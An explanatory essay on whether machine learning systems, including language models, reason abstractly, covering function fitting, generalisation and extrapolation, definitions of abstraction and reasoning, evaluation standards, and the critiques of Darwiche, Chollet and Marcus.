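# Abstract Reasoning in Machine Learning Systems and the Limits of Learned Functions

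## Learned functions and how they generalise

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older methods used rules written by a programmer. Its most successful products, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers so that the formula's outputs match the examples. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether such systems can reason abstractly. Critics hold that they only fit functions to data, and so cannot apply a general rule to a case unlike their examples. Their opponents reply that a fitted function can carry out a rule, and that some now do. Both sides rely on the same few technical ideas about how functions are fitted to data and when they give correct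 answers on new inputs.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A function takes an input and returns an output. A function with parameters also contains numbers that a person or procedure must still choose. In f(x) = wx, the input is x and the only parameter is w. Suppose the only example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The loss measures how far the function's outputs are from those in the examples. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (2w − 6)².

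Gradient descent is the usual way to make the loss small. If w starts at 0, the loss is 36 and its slope is −24, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from w, which raises w to 2.4 and lowers the loss to 1.44. The next step takes w to 2.88 and the loss to about 0.06, and further steps approach w = 3, where the loss is zero. Training a network repeats this for every parameter at once, usually with a small random batch of the examples at each step.

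A neural network arranges its parameters in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by some parameters, adds others, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. One popular choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. A network built from ReLU layers therefore computes a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, and training shifts the creases and tilts the pieces until the surface lies close to the data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends the view that such networks can understand things in a limited sense, yet grants that taken literally they are "sophisticated curve fitters". The general term for a formula of this sort is a function approximator. (With enough pieces a network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, which is the content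 of the universal approximation theorem.)

### Right on the examples, right on new cases

A low loss shows that the formula matches its training examples, but not that it will give the right output for new inputs, which is what users care about. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definitions for a classifier, a function that sorts inputs into classes. Its empirical error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so practitioners keep some examples out of training and use the error on this test data as an estimate.

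These definitions assume that the training examples and the fresh cases are drawn independently from the same source. This source is the training distribution, which is the range of inputs a system trained on and how often each kind occurs. Good test results therefore support claims only about further inputs of the same kinds in the same proportions.

A perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that a network will generalise, even to new examples from the same distribution. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. They trained a network of about 1.6 million parameters on photographs with their correct labels, then trained the same architecture on the same photographs with random labels. Both networks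 reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set. On the test photographs the first scored 85.75 per cent and the second 9.78 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the second network had to memorise the label of each photograph. Neither the training score nor the architecture therefore shows whether a network has memorised its training labels or learned something that generalises.

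The result also exposed a limit of classical learning theory, which guarantees a small generalisation gap when the set of functions a network could compute is not too flexible. A set that can match random labels is far too flexible for the guarantee to apply. Later experiments also found double descent, summarised by Freeborn, in which test error first falls as networks grow, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit every training example, then falls again. A popular explanation is that training favours simple functions among the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the older theory had theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalisation, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual function and have no such theorem. It is well established that networks often do well on new cases from the training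 distribution, but why they do so is still an open question.

### Inside and outside the data

A second kind of failure appears when new inputs come from somewhere else, and a school-level example displays it completely. Let the target be sin x for x between 0 and π, where the curve makes a single arch, and let the formula be a quadratic, c₀ + c₁x + c₂x². The loss is the squared error added up over the whole interval. A formula this simple needs no gradient descent, since setting the slope of the loss to zero gives three linear equations for the three parameters. Kennedy, in *Least Squares Examples*, a set of university course notes, solves them exactly:

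- c₀ = 12/π − 120/π³ ≈ −0.050
- c₁ = −60/π² + 720/π⁴ ≈ 1.312
- c₂ = 60/π³ − 720/π⁵ ≈ −0.418

No other quadratic has a smaller loss on this interval. Its values at a few points are as follows.

| x | sin x | Best quadratic | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| π/2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| π | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −3.14 | 2.14 |
| 2π | 0 | −8.30 | 8.30 |

The training distribution here is uniform on the interval from 0 to π. Predicting inside that range is interpolation, and the quadratic's error there is at most about 0.05. Predicting outside it is extrapolation, and by 2π the error is more than a hundred times larger. The fitting worked correctly, but a downward parabola never turns back up as a sine wave does after its trough, and the data contained no trough. If the formula had been a·sin(bx), with a and b fitted, the same data would have given a = b =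 1 and correct predictions at every x. How accurate a fitted function is beyond its data depends on whether its form continues as the target does.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation as prediction on inputs that the training distribution never produces. They proved that, in an idealised two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width, the output soon becomes linear as inputs move away from the origin in any direction. In their experiments with ordinary networks, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Such networks therefore miss most curved targets, but they can extrapolate a linear target correctly if the training data extend in every direction. In *Exactness at Inference*, a preprint that argues the critics' case, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² for x between −3 and 3. The fit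 was almost exact within that range and failed immediately outside it. A ReLU network that continues at the slope it has at x = 3 would return about 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. On the target |x|, which consists of two straight lines meeting at zero, a ReLU network extrapolates with practically no error.

Not all networks extrapolate in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the outputs of networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is roughly the best single guess for the training data. The failure looks milder than straight-line extrapolation and is arguably harder to notice.

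### Thousands of input dimensions

With one input, a new value is "inside the data" if it lies between the smallest and largest training values. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, so it needs a more general definition. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used the usual geometric one, in which a new input counts as interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training inputs. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, new points start to fall inside the hull only when the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at 100 dimensions. Since image classifiers do well on test photographs that practically all lie outside the hull,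 Balestriero and colleagues concluded that these systems extrapolate all the time and that the distinction is a poor guide to performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric argument that test pictures fall outside the convex hull of the training pictures, but disputed the choice of coordinates. In the small networks he studied, the last layer before the output represented each picture as 128 numbers. He trained a second network to compress these numbers and reconstruct them, and found that eight, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, most of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. Closeness to training examples also tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. Even in raw pixels, test pictures may be only a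 modest distance outside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27 per cent of the hull's diameter.

Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, which seems sensible. Natural photographs occupy a thin, curved region of the space of possible pixel values. A new photograph can fall outside the hull of the old ones but still lie in that region, close to many of them. If a definition counts nearly every prediction as extrapolation, it cannot separate easy cases from hard ones, so a looser definition is more useful. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) treats interpolation as prediction where the training distribution supplies plenty of data, and notes that performance often degrades quickly elsewhere. Inputs unlike those of the training distribution are called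 out of distribution, though how unlike they must be, and in which respect, has to be decided case by case.

Another source of confusion is that statisticians also use "interpolation" for a model that fits its training data perfectly, as in the title of the paper by Sterkenburg and colleagues. That sense concerns the training score, not where a new input lies.

### From text to the next token

A language model is a function approximator whose input is text. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. A transformer, the network architecture behind most large language models, then revises these lists through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first stage, called attention, the network computes for each position how much weight to give every earlier position, and mixes in information from those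 positions in proportion. In the second, a small feedforward network transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a case that illustrates the role of attention. After the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to", the natural next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this prediction to a group of components that pick out the names in the text, suppress the one that has occurred twice, and output the other. The components could not do this if each position had access only to its own word.

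The first stage of training, pre-training, uses a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. The loss is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This trains the model to imitate text and rewards plausible continuations. As Chan and colleagues point out, a good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be reproducing its source faithfully. Later stages, called post-training, change the target. In instruction tuning, the model still imitates text, but the text consists of requests paired with good responses, and the loss is calculated only on the response.

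Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do for each token. Writing intermediate steps gives the model more passes to compute with and stores results in text that later passes can use. A model asked for 17 × 24 outright must produce the first digit of the answer in a single pass. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, later passes can add these results to get 408.

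Reinforcement learning on checked answers trains a model to make good use of the text it writes before its final answer. The model writes one or more complete attempts at a problem, and a checker compares each final answer with the known one or runs the program that the model wrote. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. A language model that writes long chains of thought, usually as a result of such training, is called a reasoning model. In imitation learning, a person's text supplies the correct next token at every step. Here the model produces its own training text, and only the outcome is checked. Training can therefore strengthen a method that no one demonstrated, provided the model produces it often enough to earn the reward, but it can also strengthen a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer.

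After pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the system is still a formula with parameters set by gradient descent, and it maps a text to probabilities for the next token. In the earlier examples, the quadratic extended its arch a little way and then went badly wrong, while the network fitted to |x| had in effect learned the rule and stayed accurate at any distance. Both looked equally successful on inputs close to the training data. It is an open question whether a system built in this way applies general rules, like the network, or only extends its examples locally, like the quadratic.

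## What counts as abstraction and as reasoning

Researchers disagree about what counts as applying general rules, so whether a language model does so depends partly on the definition used. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, found little consensus on what an abstract reasoner is or what evidence would show that a model is one. Some of the dispute is about the models, but much of it arises because people use the same name for different tests.

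### Abstraction

Abstraction means treating different cases as the same in one respect and ignoring the rest, so that a rule carries over to new cases. The expressions "70 + 31", "LXX + XXXI" and "01000110 + 00011111" look different because they use decimal, Roman and binary notation. If we ignore the notation and consider only the numbers, all three are the same problem, with the answer 101, and one rule of addition covers them.

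*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines abstraction as a function f that turns a concrete case c into an abstract feature f(c). Reasoning is a function Re that takes this feature and a rule r and returns a conclusion, Re(f(c), r). The paper describes f as a kind of compression that produces a shorter string containing only what matters. In its example, f turns the binary sum above into the words "binary addition operation". That drops too much, because every binary sum becomes the same string and Re would have to give them all the same answer. A better requirement is that the rule has the same correct answer for c and c′ whenever f(c) = f(c′). For addition, f must keep the two numbers but may drop the notation, and the result need not be shorter.

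Compression is therefore different from abstraction. A zip program shortens a document without ignoring anything, since it can restore every character, and it never treats two different documents as the same. But compression and abstraction often occur together. For example, the shortest way to store a million correct sums is to store a procedure for addition.

Categorisation sorts things into classes. Recognising a poodle and a greyhound as dogs involves abstraction, because dogs share features that support further conclusions, such as that both probably bark. But members of a class need not share such features. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on randomly labelled photographs, and it put every training photograph in its assigned class, even though the class gave no other information about the photograph.

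Memory stores particular cases, and can store them in full detail. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person who can reason about addition can solve any sum and quickly learn to add in another number base, while a person who has only memorised that 23 + 37 = 60 can do neither. Mitchell also cites Wu and colleagues, who concluded from tests of language models that memorisation and reasoning can coexist to varying degrees.

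Abstraction also comes in levels. For example, a picture might be a single row of red, blue, green and white tiles, written as R, B, G and W.

| Judgement | Example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| These two pictures are alike | R B R and R B B | One mismatched tile |
| Both are symmetrical | R B R and G W W G | Colour and length |
| Both follow the same rule | R B becomes R B B R; G W R becomes G W R R W G | The starting row |
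| Both rules are inverses of each other | "Add the mirror image" and "remove the right half" | Tiles and mirrors altogether |

A claim that a model can or cannot abstract needs to specify the level of abstraction, as rows of coloured tiles illustrate. Counting matching tiles is enough to judge that two rows are alike. Symmetry depends on how the tiles are arranged, so a row in entirely new colours can be symmetric. A mirror rule, which appends a row's reflection to it, relates one row to another and works on any row. Being inverses is a relation between rules. For example, removing the right half of a mirrored row undoes the mirror rule, just as subtracting 3 undoes adding 3. A system that detects symmetry perfectly may be useless at working out which rule undoes which.

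### Behaviour, mechanism and acquisition

"Reasoning" is at least as broad a word as "abstraction". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Mitchell also includes induction, analogy and common sense. Ma and colleagues separate tasks that supply the rule from tasks in which the solver must infer it. In the first kind, a solver might be given the rule for binary addition and have to apply it. In the second, it might be given only examples, such as "2 #op 3" giving 5 and "7 #op 2" giving 9, and have to infer that #op means addition before answering "5 #op 4".

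Researchers judge success at such tasks by at least three standards. The behaviour standard requires right answers on new cases. Most evaluation uses this standard. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), evaluators compute a model's performance from a task, a dataset and a metric, and typically infer from it whether the model has the ability in question. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that he considers it more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their results because of how they got them.

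Ma and colleagues propose a stricter test of behaviour. They measure the share of problems a model gets right in the usual symbols (Γ), then change the symbols throughout, for instance writing A and B for the binary digits 0 and 1, and measure the share again (Γ_M). The difference, Δ = Γ − Γ_M, measures how much the model depends on familiar symbols. A model that scores 0.9 and then 0.5 has a Δ of 0.4, which suggests that much of its success came from memorised material. A Δ near zero is a good result only if Γ is high, because a model that fails every problem also has a Δ of zero.

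Under the mechanism standard, right answers count only if a general procedure produced them. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell illustrates the need for this standard with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop. Neural networks can also get right answers by relying on incidental cues. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review (2026), Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because the photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. The linguist Tal Linzen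 told Quanta Magazine that users want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

The acquisition standard comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the data or practice it receives) and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs with no built-in knowledge of chess reach the same playing strength, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. On this definition the first is far more intelligent, but a chess match between them wouldn't show the difference because it would test only skill, which is the output of intelligence. To measure this efficiency, Chollet built the ARC puzzles,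 which require a solver to infer a rule from a few examples.

Chollet does not claim that this is the only correct definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark made from one kind of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

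### A lookup table, a calculator and a person who slips

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the mechanism that produces it. The machine's programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. At each turn the machine finds an entry that begins with the conversation so far and prints the reply that follows. Its answers are as good as an intelligent person's, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

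The machine passes any behavioural test that stays within the list. It fails the mechanism standard because it only retrieves entries, and it fails Chollet's because it acquires no new skills. Chollet warns that unlimited priors or experience can produce great skill with little or no power to generalise. A lookup table for adding any two numbers of up to ten digits needs about 10²⁰ entries, whereas the school method needs 200 facts (one for each pair of digits, with and without a carry) and works for numbers of any length.

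Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Defenders of behavioural tests can therefore reply that any real system that answers correctly across such a wide range must use something more compact than a list. This is a good argument against pure memorisation, but it does not show that the system uses general rules, since a large collection of partial shortcuts would also be far smaller than the table.

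A pocket calculator uses a general procedure and gives right answers to sums nobody has entered before. Within arithmetic, it meets the behaviour and mechanism standards, but it fails Chollet's because it cannot learn. Many people would still hesitate to say it reasons. One explanation is that its users do the abstraction when they turn a question about apples or interest rates into digits, and its engineers supplied the rule. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, the calculator computes Re, and people provide both f and r.

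The person who knows how to carry digits but sometimes forgets creates the opposite problem. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell applies the distinction to two students, one who understands the method but freezes when tested and another who has memorised the textbook's solution and succeeds until the problem changes. The second student can easily score higher on a test.

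The mechanism standard ranks them correctly, but applying it requires evidence beyond the score. It helps to know whether the errors are scattered or confined to unfamiliar problems, and whether the person corrects them on a second attempt. Without such evidence, people can excuse any failure of a favoured system as a slip.

### From chance to near-perfect scores

How we interpret the experiments of Yun and colleagues depends largely on which standard we choose. They began with a claim from *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Bao and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models on inferring patterns from a few examples. The models performed poorly, and Gendron and colleagues attributed this to difficulty recognising new abstract patterns rather than difficulty understanding the instructions.

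Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on seven tasks. In ACRE, the model reads which groups of objects switched on a light and must decide whether the light would be on, off or undetermined for another object or group. In RAVEN, the model reads descriptions of eight panels of shapes and must supply the ninth. In pointer-value retrieval, the first number in a list gives the position of the item to return. Three smaller tasks involve transforming lists of numbers, matching numbers to colour words, and checking whether a letter appears in a list. The seventh is a text version of ARC.

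The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which dates from 2023. In a zero-shot test, meaning one without any training on the task, it did badly:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN, multiple choice | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| ACRE, in words | 26.4 | 33.3 |
| Letter in a list | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Pointer-value retrieval | 21.8 | – |
| ARC | 1.0 | – |
| RAVEN, no options given | 0.0 | – |

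They then trained only the embedding layer, which converts each token into its first list of numbers. On the text versions of ACRE and multiple-choice RAVEN, the model scored nearly perfectly, about as well as a version with all its layers adjusted. Its ARC scores stayed low, which they attribute to ARC's complexity and very long inputs. They found a similar effect with pictures. The model scored 26.4 per cent when it read captions of the ACRE scenes. When they trained a new visual component to convert an image of each object into numbers, leaving the language layers unchanged, it scored 95.5 per cent on test problems of the same kind as the training ones.

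Yun and colleagues report that the tuning does not necessarily transfer across datasets. To examine why, they tuned the embeddings on a variant of RAVEN with one shape per panel, then continued on two harder variants. With as few as 80 examples from a harder variant, the model came close to what direct training achieved with the full 8,000. The benefit was almost as large when they shuffled the labels in the first variant, which destroys its logic, so most of what carried over was familiarity with the words that describe the panels.

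Defenders of language models can point to the layers that stayed frozen. An embedding table gives a token the same numbers wherever it appears, so it cannot compare two panels or keep track of which objects lit the lamp. The frozen layers must have done this, which suggests that they already contained somewhat general machinery and only needed input in a suitable form. Yun and colleagues draw a comparison with older AI programs built on SQL, a database language. Nobody would expect such a program to read a database in a different format, and its failure to do so would not show that its rules weren't abstract.

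Critics can point out that supplying that form took thousands of labelled examples, while a person can usually start from the instructions. Yun and colleagues also accept that the new embeddings might do more than translate, by encoding some processing specific to the task. The model therefore fails on behaviour without tuning, passes some tasks with it, and does poorly on acquisition. There is some evidence in its favour on mechanism, but too little to establish a general procedure. The safest conclusion is that a zero-shot failure does not prove that a model lacks the machinery for a task. Scores from a model this old don't show how well the systems of 2026 perform, but the same question of interpretation arises for any model that needs adapting.

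Yun and colleagues add an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thermostat connected to different equipment can regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Richer systems are harder to repurpose this way because their organisation becomes specific to their surroundings, but they can adapt when these change. Requiring success without adaptation is therefore a strange test of how human-like a model is, though it makes more sense for an engineer who wants to reuse one model cheaply for many jobs.

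### People as the yardstick

One argument for measuring machines against people is that people are the only agreed example of general reasoners, and psychologists have long experience of testing them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes AI capabilities in relation to human cognitive abilities for a similar reason, drawing on decades of psychology and neuroscience. Comparison with people can also make a test harder to pass by brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that Chollet compares how much data a machine and an ordinary person each need to solve a new puzzle, so a machine cannot easily succeed by training on more data.

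Tests designed for people rest on assumptions about people, which is an argument against using them to evaluate machines. As Mitchell notes in her Yale Review essay, a bar examination predicts something about a candidate partly because no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, want researchers to give up the practice. A *Science* article from August 2026 makes a similar complaint, according to the summary in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre. It argues that the old goal of imitating people still shapes debates about general intelligence, although the Turing test itself has largely fallen out of use. People are also an imperfect standard for abstract reasoning, because they too reason better about familiar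 situations than unfamiliar ones.

In 2026, Mitchell describes AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence, which learns and reasons by different means from ours. She accepts its achievements, and in the July interview, while discussing how an AI model had solved a long-standing geometry problem, she called it creative to bring together two unexpected ideas that work. She objects to inferring a broad ability from a benchmark score without control experiments, varied problems and study of the errors. She also doubts that real understanding is a single thing, and suggests that deep understanding may mean success along many dimensions at once. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) puts this into practice by testing competence with a rule in five ways, whereas the standard test checks only whether the model can apply it.

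There is some tension between calling these systems alien and counting their unhuman errors against them. Unfamiliar errors make a system harder to supervise, but that is separate from whether it reasons. A failure caused by harmless rewording is more serious because it shows that the system, like a person who failed the same way, was not applying a rule that covers both versions. Human performance is most useful for checking that a problem is solvable and that a variation is harmless. It is a poor definition of reasoning, since a general procedure need not resemble anything people do.

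The main kinds of evidence about AI reasoning address different standards. Theorems about what networks can represent and learn concern mechanism, because they limit which procedures a network could contain or training could find. Studies of a network's internal workings address mechanism directly. Experiments with new combinations of familiar parts, or with altered problems, measure behaviour, and also give indirect evidence of mechanism when the new cases are far enough from the training data. Puzzles with unstated rules come closest to testing Chollet's standard, provided the model has not trained heavily on similar ones. A proof of a previously unproved theorem is strong behavioural evidence, because the model could not have memorised it, but on its own it does not show how general the procedure was or how much data the model needed to acquire it.

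## The argument that fitting functions is not reasoning

According to one long-standing argument, no neural network can meet the mechanism standard, whatever it scores on tests, because training only fits functions to data. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained network is a function fitted to data.
2. A fitted function is reliable only near its data.
3. Abstract reasoning must give right answers far from the data.
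4. So a trained network does not reason abstractly.

The conclusion follows if "near" and "far" keep the same meaning throughout. Few critics write out all four lines of the argument, and the best-known critics stress different parts.

### Darwiche, Chollet and Marcus

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) divides AI into two approaches. A model-based system represents knowledge about its subject and draws conclusions from it using logic or probability. A function-based system maps inputs, such as pixels, directly to the desired outputs. In his example, someone blows air into a balloon, which raises a lever resting on top. We could record the amount of air X and the lever's position Y many times and fit Y = f(X). This function might be all we need to operate the device, but we couldn't use it to predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, because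 nothing in the formula corresponds to the balloon.

Darwiche borrows a second example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A driver with a list of turns is stuck when a road is closed, while a driver with a map can find another way. Adding instructions for every possible closure would be impractical, because a town with 40 streets has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations of open and closed streets.

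Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, made a geometric argument in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 essay on the blog of his software library, Keras. He described a deep learning model as a chain of "simple, continuous geometric transformations" from one space of numbers to another. Learning such a mapping requires examples packed densely across the inputs, and the mapping fails when new inputs differ even slightly from those examples. He called this limited ability local generalisation, and contrasted it with the extreme generalisation of people, who can adapt to radically new situations with little or no new data. He concluded that deep learning could not do programming, long-term planning or anything else that needs reasoning, however much data it had.

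The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that simple layered networks handle general rules badly. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) concentrates on rules that apply to every input and give each one a different output, such as the identity function, f(x) = x, or adding "-ed" to a verb to form the past tense. Memorised answers do not help, because every new input needs a new answer. He concludes that these networks "do not offer an adequate basis for cognition". In *Deep Learning*, an appraisal from 2018, Marcus asks for other techniques to supplement deep learning, which is a weaker claim than line 4. In February 2026, in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, he quoted his 2012 statement that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes and would struggle to acquire abstract ideas. He thinks the statement still holds, and cites a new review of reasoning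 failures in language models. Such failures are good evidence that these systems are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they never apply a rule, just as a student's mistakes do not prove that the student only memorises.

### Anything that reasons computes a function

Darwiche grants that "every behavior, intelligent or not, can be captured by a function". A person's behavior would be a function from everything their senses have taken in to their next action. Calculators and logicians also turn inputs into outputs. Describing networks as functions therefore doesn't distinguish them from things that reason, and an argument based on that description alone would imply that nobody reasons.

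Darwiche is asking the narrower questions of whether the function for a given task has a compact form that a machine can evaluate efficiently, and whether people can find that function from the data they have. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Darwiche replies in a footnote that a rulebook good enough to do this would be impossibly large, much as Block's table of conversations would be.

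A table of directions for every combination of road closures would be too large to build, but the function can be computed without one. A standard route-finding program takes the map, the closures and the destination as input and returns a route. The program is short and handles all 1.1 trillion combinations. Darwiche would call it model-based because it consults a map. If training set a network's parameters so that its layers carried out a similar method, the result would be a fitted function that reasons from a model. His two categories describe how engineers build a system, so they do not settle what a trained network does internally.

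At a 2017 workshop, some researchers told Darwiche that deep learning learns representations, since engineers design each architecture to suit its task. He answered that the architecture only narrows the set of functions that training can reach, and that training still rewards the network purely for matching the right outputs. He is right about the reward, but if an internal map is the best available way to match those outputs, training also reinforces the map.

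### Systems with search, tools and practice

Darwiche argued that the tasks neural networks had mastered by 2017 barely rose to the level of what animals can do. People objected that no animal plays Go, but the program AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players. He replied that AlphaGo was not a neural network, because it combined networks with a search through possible moves and replies, practice games against itself and reinforcement learning. Only some of its components were functions learned from input–output pairs.

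This reply defends his claim about networks by narrowing it. By the same reasoning, a language model that runs code, or that generates twenty solutions and keeps the one that passes a check, is not purely function-based either. An argument that fitted functions cannot reason would then apply to only one component of such a system.

Chollet faces a similar difficulty. In *The future of deep learning*, also on the Keras blog, he accepts that a recurrent network, which applies the same transformation in a loop, is slightly less limited than a network that makes a single pass. He still considers it very limited, partly because it carries information from step to step as points in a continuous space. A language model writing a chain of thought also runs in a loop, but it passes on words and digits as well, which are discrete symbols. Chollet seems to allow for this in a comment quoted in *François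 Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, where he says that language models cannot adapt to novelty, "at least until" someone uses them in a search loop or something similar.

Critics therefore have to decide whether premise 1 describes a single pass through the network or the whole system. On the first reading, the premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't cover systems that make thousands of passes and check their work. On the second, "function" again has its broad sense, which excludes nothing.

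The quadratic's data came from one fixed interval. In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own data through trial and error, so the range of examples can grow as it improves.

A combined system can also succeed because people did the reasoning for it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test on a set of small video games that come without instructions. Using software in which programmers had hand-coded a strategy for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

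### How far a fitted rule reaches

Premise 2, that a fitted function is reliable only near its data, is true or false depending on what the function computes. It is true of the quadratic fitted to a sine wave but false of a·sin(bx) fitted to the same data.

In *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that deep networks are poorly suited to step-by-step ideas such as carrying a digit. Transformers trained on hundreds of thousands of sums become very accurate but still make occasional mistakes. He attributes these mistakes to the networks' use of continuous, smooth transformations, which he considers better suited to perception.

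Continuity alone is not the obstacle, as a short calculation shows. Let s be the total of two digits and an incoming carry, so that s is always a whole number from 0 to 19. The outgoing carry should be 0 if s is at most 9, and 1 otherwise. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

If s is 7, both terms are zero and the carry is 0. If s is 13, the terms are 4 and 3, and the carry is 1. The formula rises continuously between 9 and 10, but a total of whole digits never falls between those values. A loop that applies the formula to each column in turn adds numbers of any length without error. The mistakes Chollet describes must have another cause, and the most likely is that gradient descent did not find parameters like these.

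Marcus's favourite example, the identity function, shows how training can miss a simple rule. Suppose a network is trained to copy numbers from 0 to 31, written as five binary digits, but its examples are all even, so their last digit is always 0. Given 7, which is 00111, a simple network with separate parameters for each output digit will tend to return 00110. Gradient descent adjusts a parameter in proportion to the input it multiplies. Because the last input was 0 in every example, the parameter linking it to the last output never changed, while training pushed that output towards 0.

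The examples fit "copy the number" and "copy the first four digits and write 0" equally well. People find the first rule more natural, but nothing in the data favours it. A network that uses the same parameters for every position must treat the last digit like the others, so it can copy odd numbers correctly after seeing only even ones. Brugiapaglia, Tupper and Liu point out in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* that it is easy to build sensitivity to sameness into a system. It is harder to determine when a system can learn it from examples without such help, and they offer a framework for answering this question with proofs.

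Chollet's chapter also calls a trained model a static database, on the grounds that its parameters are frozen after training and it can only retrieve. Bui's single-author preprint, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), similarly dismisses neural networks as "static function approximators". But Chollet also says that a language model has collected millions of small text-processing programs. A system that retrieves a program for addition and runs it on two new numbers produces an answer that was never in the database, as a pocket calculator does with its own fixed program.

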